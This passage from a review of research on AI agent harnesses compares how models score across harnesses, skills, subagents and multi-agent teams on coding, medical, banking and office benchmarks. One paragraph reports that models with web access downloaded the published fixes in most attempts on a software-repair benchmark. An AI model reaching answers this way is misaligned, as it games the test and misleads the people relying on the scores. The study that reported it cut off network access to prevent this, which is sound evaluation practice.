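On the Level 2 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst harness was 4 points on Level 1 and 6 on Level 2. Even these gaps may overstate the effect of the harness, because three identical harnesses would show some gap between best and worst by chance.

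Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, as one would also expect from the bitter lesson. Within the Claude family this held on Level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. It did not hold on Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

A harness gap can come from a harness that lowers a model's score, but the prediction assumes the gap measures how much help the model needs. On Level 1 the plan-first harness pulled Haiku down to 23%, while Opus already scored 83% in the plain loop and had little left to gain. On Level 2 the plain loop left Opus a lot of room to improve, and the extra structure helped it. Model family also mattered more than model strength. The harness with a rater clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 for the Claude models but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, and the data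 aren't enough to explain why.

The 28-point gap reflects both the loop and the tools, because the ReAct loop kept its original tools, including a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor instead. Those two planning harnesses had identical tools and gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, so Opus's large effect appears only in the comparisons where the tools differed. Gemini's scores are better evidence that structure matters, since it scored 86% in the plan-first harness and 75% in the one with a rater.

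Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off to save money, although the registered plan was to leave it on. Writing a plan before acting does some of what a reasoning model does by itself, so the gains from planning might well shrink with reasoning on, as Brown says happened to the systems built around GPT-4o.

Finally, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the test software could not read, which ended the run. This happened mostly to Claude models in the planning harnesses, where about a fifth of Opus's Level 2 attempts never finished. The gap is 14 points if those attempts count as wrong and 28 if they are left out. The harness did not cause the errors, which is a reason to leave the unfinished attempts out. But the errors occurred when the model fetched web pages, so the remaining attempts may be an easier mix than ReAct's.

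### Coding tasks and the missing control

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. Each task was worth two percentage points, and only MiniMax's 8-point gap came close to being distinguishable from chance.

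The harnesses failed in different ways, and the pattern held for both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands more often finished with a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These failures create quite different problems for someone supervising the work, even though the pass rates are similar.

The headline result was that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This figure may be unreliable. Goose's reported total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which seems far too few for a program that resends its instructions and history at every step, and Vats and Golev list differences in token counting among the possible causes of the gap. Providers also charge much less for resent text they have already processed, so even a true 40-fold gap in tokens would mean a smaller gap in cost.

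A more basic problem with a comparison like this is that two runs of the same harness will also disagree, because a model's answers vary. Liu and Han (2026) address this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three harnesses and then rerunning them with nothing changed. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real software projects. The harnesses were Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, OpenCode, and the minimal mini-SWE-agent.

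On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the original harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. For the two models checked, when only one harness solved a task in the first run, the other had about an even chance of winning that task in the second. A single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 other tasks, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference by the usual test. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

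On those 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over the four models that attempted them, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about 1.2 points. This is some of the best evidence on whether an elaborate harness beats a simple one, and on software repair with these models it barely does. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

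Some pairs of model and harness showed real effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. It often hit the limit on response length, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not ask the model to continue. Raising the limit helped, but not enough to be sure that this was the whole cause. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

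Costs varied more than scores and also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode for no detectable gain. Short instructions don't guarantee a cheap run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent was the lightest harness but used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history grows with each step.

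Liu and Han also cut off the network, because in early runs with web access the model had downloaded the published fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. With access left on, a harness with a better search tool would presumably have scored higher even if it were no better for programming.

### Medical tasks

Hospital work varies more than software repair, and the harness mattered more there. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 107 medical tasks in four groups: computing clinical scores from a patient's database record, finding a single fact in a history of 70 to 100 consultations, processing clinical data (for example, to find the trials a patient could join), and doing hospital administration in a web browser. Five models with public weights attempted every task three times in each of five harnesses, for 8,025 runs.

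| Part of the variation | Clinical scores | Long histories | Clinical data | Browser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Repeated runs | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

The harness explains about a quarter of the variation on average, but its share ranges from 15% for clinical scores to 40% for long histories. These averages mix tasks of very different difficulty. No combination of model and harness averaged above about 0.16 out of 1 on clinical scores. None solved more than about a tenth of the clinical data tasks, which is why luck explains so much of the variation there. The models were small enough to run locally, so the shares might be quite different for the strongest commercial models.

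No harness was best in all 20 combinations of model and task group. The leader's advantage over the runner-up was large enough to rule out chance in only two of them, and in both the leader was Claude Code running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

On these tasks, the harness affected whether a model produced an answer much more than how good the answer was. When Wang and colleagues compared scores on only the questions that every harness had answered, the harnesses were within 2 to 6 points of each other in eight of ten cases. But the proportion of runs that produced any answer differed by as much as 54 points. With one of the Qwen models, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs on clinical scores.

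Wang and colleagues also counted answers that appeared only in the model's final message and not in the file the task specified. These made up about one in six answers, and excluding them would have changed some harness rankings.

#### Switching off one mechanism at a time

Comparing whole products doesn't show which part of a product is responsible for a difference in results. Wang and colleagues therefore also built MH-Lab, a small harness with three switches, and used it to run Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on all the tasks. The first switch controls whether the harness summarises old history as the model's input fills up. The second adds a written plan to the model's input at every step, which the model can update. The third controls whether the harness shows the model all its tools from the start or makes it search for them.

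The biggest difference came from summarising on the browser tasks. Without it, 67 of 72 runs with Qwen overflowed the input limit. Qwen's success rate fell from 44% to about 5%, and GPT-OSS's fell from 18% to about 1%. On clinical scores, where runs are shorter, removing the summaries changed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues had set the input limit low so that summarising would happen often. At the models' normal limits it happened in only 2 to 5% of runs, so it can't explain much of the difference between the five products.

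On browser tasks, GPT-OSS without a plan stopped after a median of 63 turns instead of 176, and its success rate dropped by 18 points, while Qwen's success rate did not change. On clinical scores, Qwen without a plan failed to produce the required output in 47 of 96 runs, compared with 24 with one, though its average score stayed about the same.

Hiding the tools took up more input space here, although it is meant to save it. The models found a tool through the search and then called it by name, but this harness required a separate calling function and rejected those calls. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 runs on clinical scores, which used three times as many tokens for the same result. Qwen also lost 14 points on long histories.

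Two checks on the commercial-style harnesses are consistent with this. Turning off tool search in Hermes raised Qwen's score from 17% to 50% on 12 browser tasks. In ZeroClaw, adding a reminder to file the answer when the answer file was missing raised its score on long histories from 42% to 51%. This small change made a larger difference than most of those Liu and Han measured between whole coding harnesses.

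### Rankings that change with the model and the task

The largest of these studies, by Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers 52,168 runs, mostly from pairing each of four models with each of four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four attempts per task. It counts failed runs separately from wrong answers. On software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but MiniMax won by 63% to 32% in OpenCode.

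Harness rankings vary just as much between tasks. Kimi K2.7 solved 49% of the software repairs in OpenCode and 11% in Codex, but on a benchmark with very long inputs it solved 28% in OpenCode and 54% in Codex. On simulated office work lasting several days, it scored 70 in OpenCode and 12 in Codex, although every Codex run finished normally. Zhang and colleagues found that in 7% of the Codex runs, the model planned an action in its reasoning and then returned nothing. These runs scored hardly worse than the others, so the main cause of the low score remains unknown. Based on this data, OpenCode would be the best single harness for several models. It stayed first whichever model or benchmark the researchers left out, while the order below it changed.

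*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks and another 26 involving images and other media. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, with a score of 65 in OpenCode and 26 in Goose. On Liu and Han's software repairs, the same model did worst in OpenCode, so the ranking of harnesses can change with the task even when the model stays the same.

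The stronger models' average scores varied less from harness to harness, as Starace predicted but only partly found. But those averages include credit for partly finished work. The share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, completed in full still varied by 9 points. Each combination of model and harness ran once, so some of this variation is luck.

A harness can also change how a model behaves when it has rules to follow. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models in a simulated bank, where they had to help customers without breaking rules based on EU law. Averaged over the models, the five harnesses handled between 87.3% and 92.1% of cases correctly. The gap between the best and worst harness was 11.5 points for one Qwen model, enough to move it from first to last among the four, but only 1.9 points for a DeepSeek model. The difference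 in harness effect between models narrowly missed statistical significance.

The best harness had a second copy of the same model review every action before the assistant took it. This cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without increasing refusals of legitimate requests. It did not reduce violations of the rule that customers have 14 days to withdraw from a loan, where the models had to count the days themselves. The reviewer presumably made the same counting mistakes as the assistant. A date calculator would be the obvious remedy.

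### Models in their makers' harnesses

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell a coding harness along with their models, and buyers often assume that a model works best in its maker's harness. It might, because a model can adapt to one harness during training. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks that mix several languages. The results give mixed support to the assumption that models do best in their own maker's harness. Claude Opus 4.8's scores seem to support it strongly, at 92.3 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 69.8 in OpenAI's Codex. But GPT-5.5 scored 80.8 in Codex, behind both Hermes (83.7) and Claude Code (81.5). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did best in Codex, and the older GLM-5.1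 scored between 78.1 and 79.0 in all four harnesses.

These figures are the best of three complete runs, which favours combinations whose results vary a lot. When the researchers instead took the best of three attempts at each task, the gap for Opus 4.8 shrank from 22.5 points to 14.1. The gap is still large, but the drop suggests that part of the loss in Codex came from failures that another attempt would have avoided.

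*PolyWorkBench* compared Anthropic's harness with a rival's for Opus 4.8. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's harness with deepagents, a neutral one designed to work with any model. The test used 80 programming problems, most of them from private company code that the models could not have seen in training. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. For Opus, the uncertainty range runs from 10 points worse in Anthropic's harness to 7.5 points better, so the study can't exclude a moderate advantage for either harness.

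The average for Opus combines two opposite results. Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on repairs to company code and 24 points ahead on programming contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Results for newer models also show at most a small advantage for the maker's harness. On Liu and Han's software repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses, but the difference could be chance, and there was none on the hardest tasks. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol did better in five other harnesses than in OpenAI's own. Buyers of Claude or GPT models have some reason to avoid a harness that a competitor built around its own models, but little reason to expect the model maker's harness to beat a good neutral one.

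### Why the results range from negligible to large

The table lists the models from least to most affected by the choice of harness, and gives the gap between the best and worst harness for each.

| Study | Models × harnesses | Tasks | Gap within one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 command-line tasks | 2 to 8 |
| Liu and Han | 4 × 3 | 445 software repairs | 2 to 9 |
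| Huyut | 4 × 5 | 156 banking cases | 2 to 12 |
| *PolyWorkBench* | 8 × 4 | 67 multilingual office tasks | 1 to 23 |
| *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* | 5 × 3 | 139 general questions | 3 to 28 |
| *Harness-Bench* | 10 × 7 | 274 general work tasks | 5 to 39 |

Some of the spread between harnesses comes from how the studies were designed. The gap between the best and worst harness tends to grow with the number of harnesses tested, and with few tasks it can be mostly chance. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and that detecting a 5-point difference reliably takes about 445 tasks.

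The harnesses also differ more in some studies than in others. Vats and Golev gave their three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and the same four skills, which removed some of the usual differences between harnesses. Starace's harnesses had different tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured how often models ask a question when a task is unclear, and found that the harness mattered more than the model. However, one unusual harness, NullClaw, accounted for about 99% of the differences between the four harnesses.

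Most of the very large gaps whose cause has been traced come from something breaking, such as a response stopping at a length limit, the harness rejecting a call, or the run ending without an answer. These failures depend on the model, because one that happens to use the format the harness expects never triggers them. They also depend on how well someone connected the harness to the test. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% on a coding benchmark with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A gap of that size is very little evidence about the harness's design. A vendor can also remove such a gap with a week of debugging, whereas a gain from better planning or better tools might be harder to copy.

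How much a mechanism helps depends on the task. Summarising old history is close to essential on a long task that would otherwise overflow the context window, but it doesn't help on a short one. This makes both the 40% harness share on long medical histories and the near-zero difference on software repairs believable.

None of these grids measures what a harness adds to a bare model, because none has a column for the bare model. The harness share covers only the differences between harnesses, so anything they all provide, such as a command line, drops out of the calculation. In the two-by-two example, if models A and B scored 5 and 10 with no harness, adding that column would raise the harness share from 30% to 91%, although neither harness would have changed. A harness share of a quarter therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of a system's ability comes from its harness.

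Researchers have good reason to leave out the bare-model column, since a bare model would score zero on most of these tasks. The closest substitute is one of Huyut's five banking harnesses, in which ordinary software looks up all the relevant facts and the model makes a single decision without calling any tools. It handled 90.5% of cases correctly, compared with 88.8% for the loop in which the model chose its own tools. Once the facts were in the input, letting the model run the process itself had no detectable benefit in this test.

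## Experiments that add one part of the harness at a time

Comparing whole harnesses can show that one beats another, but it rarely shows which part made the difference. To find out, researchers run an *ablation*, which changes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. Strictly, an ablation removes a part from a finished system, as Wang and colleagues did when they switched off summaries and plans in MH-Lab, but researchers also use the word for adding a part to a minimal system.

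These two procedures can give the same part very different credit. Suppose a minimal harness solves 40% of tasks. With better file tools it solves 50%, and with a subagent that tests the finished code it also solves 50%. With both it solves only 52%, because they mostly prevent the same mistakes. Adding the parts one at a time credits each with 10 points, while removing them one at a time from the full system credits each with 2. The interaction between them is the score with both, minus the two scores with one part, plus the score with neither:

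52 − 50 − 50 + 40 = −8

A negative interaction means that the parts overlap, while a positive one means that they depend on each other, as a search tool depends on another tool to open the pages it finds. Guo and colleagues divide a harness into six responsibilities, from what the model observes to how the system checks its work, and describe them as coupled, so we should expect interactions. Measuring every interaction among six parts would take 2⁶ = 64 versions of the harness, and researchers nearly always test far fewer.

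### Ten models in a minimal and a full harness

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, first tested whole harnesses and then examined the parts of one. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, ordered from weak to strong, in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full product. The tasks came from three benchmarks. In SWE-bench Pro, the agent repairs existing software, and in GitTaskBench it uses an existing code repository to complete a practical task. In ProgramBench, the agent can run a working program but cannot read its code, and it has to write its own version from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines long.

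On 300 software repairs, OpenCode's lead over the minimal harness shrank from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode barely helped the old DeepSeek-R1 and helped the middle models more, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it scored almost the same as the minimal harness, 34.3% against 33.7%. Gaps this small on 300 tasks could be due to chance, so the evidence for shrinking gains comes from the steady trend across the Qwen models.

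On ProgramBench the pattern reversed. Only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, too, the larger harness helped only models above a certain strength.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work. A repair usually changes a few functions and follows a familiar routine that developers may have trained recent models on, so a strong model needs little help. Writing a whole program takes much longer, and a weak model can't make good use of the added parts of the harness. The run logs fit this account. On the repairs, every Qwen model took 36 to 38 steps in OpenCode, but tool calls rose from 40 with the weakest model to 72 with the strongest, which made more calls in each step.

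Similarly, Starace found that Claude Opus 4.7's results depended on the harness mainly on the harder questions. Strong models may therefore no longer need a harness for one kind of task but still benefit from it on the next, harder kind. This complicates Brown's description of harnesses as a crutch.

### NanoHarness

Hu and colleagues then built NanoHarness, which is mini-SWE-agent plus six parts that they can switch on separately:

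- File tools let the model read part of a file, write a file, make a local edit, or find files by name, where the minimal harness offers only a command line.
- Planning gives the model a to-do list of up to ten items and reminds it to keep the list current.
- Skills are six procedures, on subjects such as diagnosing failed builds.
- Context compression saves large outputs to files, leaves short previews in the input, and trims or summarises old history.
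- General subagents follow the stages of a software project, with one each for requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair.
- Task-specific subagents study how the original program behaves, compare its output with the new program's, and review the submission.

They ran two models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. In the minimal harness, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.1.

| Part added to the minimal harness | Score, Qwen | Score, DeepSeek | Input tokens, Qwen | Input tokens, DeepSeek |
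|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.6 | +3.5 | +8% | +19% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.9 | +4.5 | +7% | −10% |
| Planning | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
| Skills | small gain | larger gain | +13% | +3% |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 | −54% | −77% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
| All six | +7.4 | +6.2 | +16% | +7% |

The effects of the parts are not additive. If file tools and task-specific subagents had independent effects, together they would raise Qwen's score by 10.5 points, but the whole of NanoHarness raises it by 7.4. NanoHarness also includes two parts that lowered the score when added alone, so a harness with only the two best parts might do better. Hu and colleagues tested each part alone and all of them together, but not that pair.

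The full NanoHarness came within about 2 points of Claude Code with Qwen and 1.4 points with DeepSeek, and OpenCode was slightly closer. A handful of fairly simple parts can therefore provide most of what these products add on ProgramBench. A company that sells a coding harness would have trouble keeping this kind of lead, because competitors could copy those parts.

### Why the parts helped or hurt

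To copy a program without seeing its code, an agent has to probe it by running it on inputs and noting the outputs. Hu and colleagues read the failed runs of the minimal harness and found that the agent often probed far too much or far too little. When rebuilding jq, a command-line tool for processing structured data, the agent in the minimal harness ran the original 133 times on fine details, missed much of the core behaviour, and passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness it probed 43 times and passed 68%. When rebuilding calcurse, a text-based calendar, the agent in the minimal harness probed only three times before it started writing, and passed 62% of the tests. In NanoHarness it probed 45 times and passed 75%. These are two chosen cases, but across all the Qwen runs the task-specific subagents made both extremes less common.

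The original program is also a nearly perfect checker, because it gives the right output for any input. The model in the minimal harness can use it too, but a subagent whose only job is to compare the two programs ensures that the check happens. The general subagents, which had no such dedicated job, raised the number of tool calls by 51% for Qwen and 83% for DeepSeek but lowered the scores, so extra activity alone can't explain why the task-specific subagents helped. It may still explain some of the gain, because Qwen wrote 54% more output with the task-specific subagents, and Hu and colleagues did not give the minimal harness the same extra allowance.

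Context compression removed details that the agent needed later, such as requirements and half-finished debugging. With compression, Qwen stopped after 62 steps instead of 104 and DeepSeek after 54 instead of 142, and both wrote far less. An agent that has lost some of its requirements may well stop before it has met them all.

The compression budget was 350,000 tokens, but Qwen's input without compression averaged only about 38,000 tokens a step. The damage therefore probably came from milder measures, such as replacing long outputs with previews, rather than from full summaries of an overflowing history. In Wang and colleagues' browser tasks, where the input limit was low, removing the summaries ruined almost every run. A developer should probably compress only when the history would otherwise exceed the input limit.

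File tools and planning have simpler explanations. File tools let the model read part of a file and edit a few lines, which keeps its actions small and its input tidy, much as the redesigned tools in SWE-agent did. A to-do list helps a little in a long job, but Qwen used 40% more output tokens when it had one.

### Skills, and two benchmarks that disagree

Skills were a minor part of NanoHarness, but companies and hobbyists have published about two million of them, according to *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper also tested how much good skills help, on 87 tasks in eight fields. Experts wrote each skill for a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. The researchers ran 18 pairings of model and harness with and without the skills. The skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every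 pairing improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found almost no benefit from adding skills. In the first version of their study, they tested 49 public software skills, each on about eleven tasks built around it, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. With the skills, the pass rate rose from 89.8% to 91.0%. Seven skills helped, three hurt and 39 made no difference, but five of the seven gains and all three losses amounted to a single task each.

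The results disagree partly because the tests left different amounts of room for improvement. For 25 of Han's 49 skills, the model had already solved every task without the skill. Models failed the average SkillsBench task two times in three, and its tasks cover fields that are less well represented in their training. Skills raised scores by 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where the training data includes a great deal of relevant text.

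The benchmarks also differ in how their tasks were chosen. The SkillsBench reviewers discarded proposed tasks that showed no measurable difference between runs with and without skills. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to distinguish between systems, but it means that the 16.6 points apply to tasks on which skills matter and give little indication of how often they do. Han and colleagues built their tasks from whatever public skills passed their filters.

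A later version of Han's study shows that lack of room for improvement was not the only reason for the small effect. It tests 98 skills on ten tasks each, in four pairings of model and harness, and scores each run by the share of checks it passes. The average was 76.6% without skills, which left plenty of room for improvement, and 76.9% with them. Four skills helped and two hurt by a statistically significant margin. If all 98 skills were useless, the usual 5% threshold would produce about five such results by chance, so the smaller of these effects may not be real.

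The two largest effects are easier to believe because they appeared in all four pairings. One skill, for programs that load their settings with a standard library called Viper, raised scores by 17.7 points. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of 40 without the skill, where agents often wrote a fragile substitute. A skill for a Python technique called asyncio lowered scores by 17.0 points.

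Han and colleagues traced one way a skill can hurt performance. A task asked for four files in a particular folder, and the skill had a template for almost exactly those files but specified a different location. Without the skill, the agent passed all 16 checks. With it, the agent followed the template, put the files in the wrong place, and failed 14 checks. In a third of the 118 cases where a skill lowered the score by 50 points or more, the work was missing or in the wrong place.

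Another skill, for a testing tool called Vitest, raised GPT-5.4-mini's score in Codex by 41 points. The model installed the software it needed to run its tests in four tasks out of ten without the skill and in all ten with it. The other three pairings of model and harness already did this nearly every time and showed no consistent gain. A skill therefore helps only to the extent that it tells the agent to do something it would not have done anyway.

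Length can also reduce a skill's benefit. In SkillsBench, compact and standard-length skills raised scores by around 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised them by 0.7. Li and colleagues also asked three strong models to write their own skills before solving the tasks with them. All three scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, though expert skills had raised the same models' scores by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the model never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes those skills contained errors stated with confidence.

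Someone who downloads a popular coding skill should expect a result close to Han's. A laboratory that writes down a specialised procedure its model doesn't know might see a gain closer to that in SkillsBench. However, SkillsBench has changed, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

Both studies gave the agent skills that belonged to the task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that in practice an agent has to choose from whatever skills its user has installed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested part of this problem by searching a collection of 37,596 published skills for ones that matched a task. The skill that seemed most relevant was often not the most useful. Ranking the candidates by whether they supported the specific operations the task required raised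 the pass rate with the top choice by 4 to 6 points.

### One agent or several on the same budget

The subagents in NanoHarness are one example of a design in which several copies of a model work as a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and total number of steps. In the first kind, the agents work independently and a final step joins their answers. In the second, a coordinator hands out the work and checks it. In the third, the agents debate as equals, and the fourth combines a coordinator with discussion. The paper tested nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks from six benchmarks.

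| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

The 80.8% financial gain in the paper's summary is the relative change from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average relative change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

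Judging by the run logs, finance and Minecraft probably came out so differently because only the finance task divided well among agents. For a question about a merger, one agent read the news and regulatory announcements, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their reports. A single agent worked through the same sources in sequence and covered them thinly. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place, and crafts it. The team split these steps among three agents. Only the one doing the crafting did anything useful, and the messages between them used up a budget that the task needed for reasoning.

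Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of the single agent.

#### The 45% rule

Practitioners are most likely to remember the rule of thumb that adding agents helps when a single agent scores below about 45% and hurts when it scores above that. The rule comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. In that model, the benefit of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the single agent's score exceeds the average. The benefit reaches zero at *z* = 0.17, or a score of about 45%.

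This is weak evidence for a threshold, because the uncertainty range for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The office tasks also don't fit, because the single agent scored 63% and the best team still did slightly better. Kim and colleagues present the figure as a practical guide rather than a law. They report that their full model picks the best design for 87% of held-out cases, but it explains only 37% of the variation in scores. A version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%.

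In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran a pre-registered test of the rule in customer service. Six models handled about 7,950 conversations with simulated airline, shop and telephone-company customers. The study compared a single agent with a team made up of a coordinator, an agent that worked the database, and an adviser on company policy, with a cap on the team's total output. The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicts a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

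Yang and Shi disclose a design fault in the team. Its coordinator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the experiment with it. The 28-point loss is therefore the result for a badly connected team, and a better connected one would probably lose by less. The one tied comparison also became a 10-point win for the team when a different model played the test customer.

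#### What a message leaves out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect teams to lose. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that one agent in a team writes for the next. If *M* depends only on *C*, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. The best possible agent reading *C* therefore does at least as well as the best possible agent reading *M*.

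Tran and Kiela allow that real models read long inputs imperfectly. When the input is long or full of distractions, a team that filters it may recover more than a single agent that loses track of it. The inequality also assumes that the team adds no information of its own. The argument therefore does not apply to the financial tasks, where each agent opened documents the others had not read and reported facts that were missing from the coordinator's input.

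Their experiments gave each design the same number of reasoning tokens, on questions that require linking several facts. A budget of 100 tokens was too small for useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the single agent was the best design or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The questions involved no tools, which leaves little work for a team to divide. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) considers more generally whether to use a budget for a single stronger agent or spread it over many. The answer depends partly on how quickly one agent improves with more computing.

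Skills can give a single agent some of a team's specialisation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens. When the library contains too many similar skills, the agent starts to pick the wrong ones. Sorting the skills into groups reduces the problem.

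### From one experiment to another model

The NanoHarness experiment tested the harness's parts with two strong models, both with their reasoning mode switched off. Weaker models did not consistently benefit from OpenCode on the same benchmark, so there is little reason to assume the parts would help them. A model that reasons at length before acting might need the to-do list less. The results also may not apply to the next generation of models, which may do by themselves what the file tools or the subagents now make models do.

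Such results can transfer badly, as studies of skills show. Han and colleagues compared the effects of their 98 skills between pairings of model and harness and found correlations between −0.11 and 0.21, so a skill's effect in one pairing predicted almost nothing about its effect in another. Cheng and colleagues tested nine pairings and found that on 37% of tasks, the same skills helped some pairings and hurt others. Some of these reversals are presumably due to chance, but a single average for "the effect of skills" clearly hides a lot of variation between pairings.

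An ablation also tests only one implementation of an idea. Yang and Shi's coordinator did badly partly because it hadn't been shown the tools, and Wang and colleagues' hidden tools failed because the harness rejected correct calls. The loss from context compression in NanoHarness was measured with one set of rules for deciding what to cut, and the experiment doesn't show whether better rules would produce a gain.

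The gains have the same limitation. The most useful part of NanoHarness was a set of subagents designed for copying a program that the agent can run, and few real projects have a finished original to compare against. This design resembles the single-benchmark harnesses that Chollet excluded from ARC Prize's scores. It might be the right design for a company that does have a reference to check against, such as one moving an old system to a new programming language.

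The obvious remedy is to repeat the experiment with a developer's own model and tasks, as Han and colleagues recommend for skills, but this is expensive. Hu and colleagues estimate that their study cost over $7,000, and it covered only eight of the 64 possible versions of NanoHarness (counting the one with no parts added), on one benchmark with two models.

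## Tests of models joined to solvers, proof checkers and other exact programs

The tasks in the NanoHarness experiment came with a finished original to check against. Few tasks do, but in some fields an exact program can do part of the work or confirm that an answer is right. Measuring what the program adds takes at least two tests, one of the model alone and one of the program alone.

### Geometry

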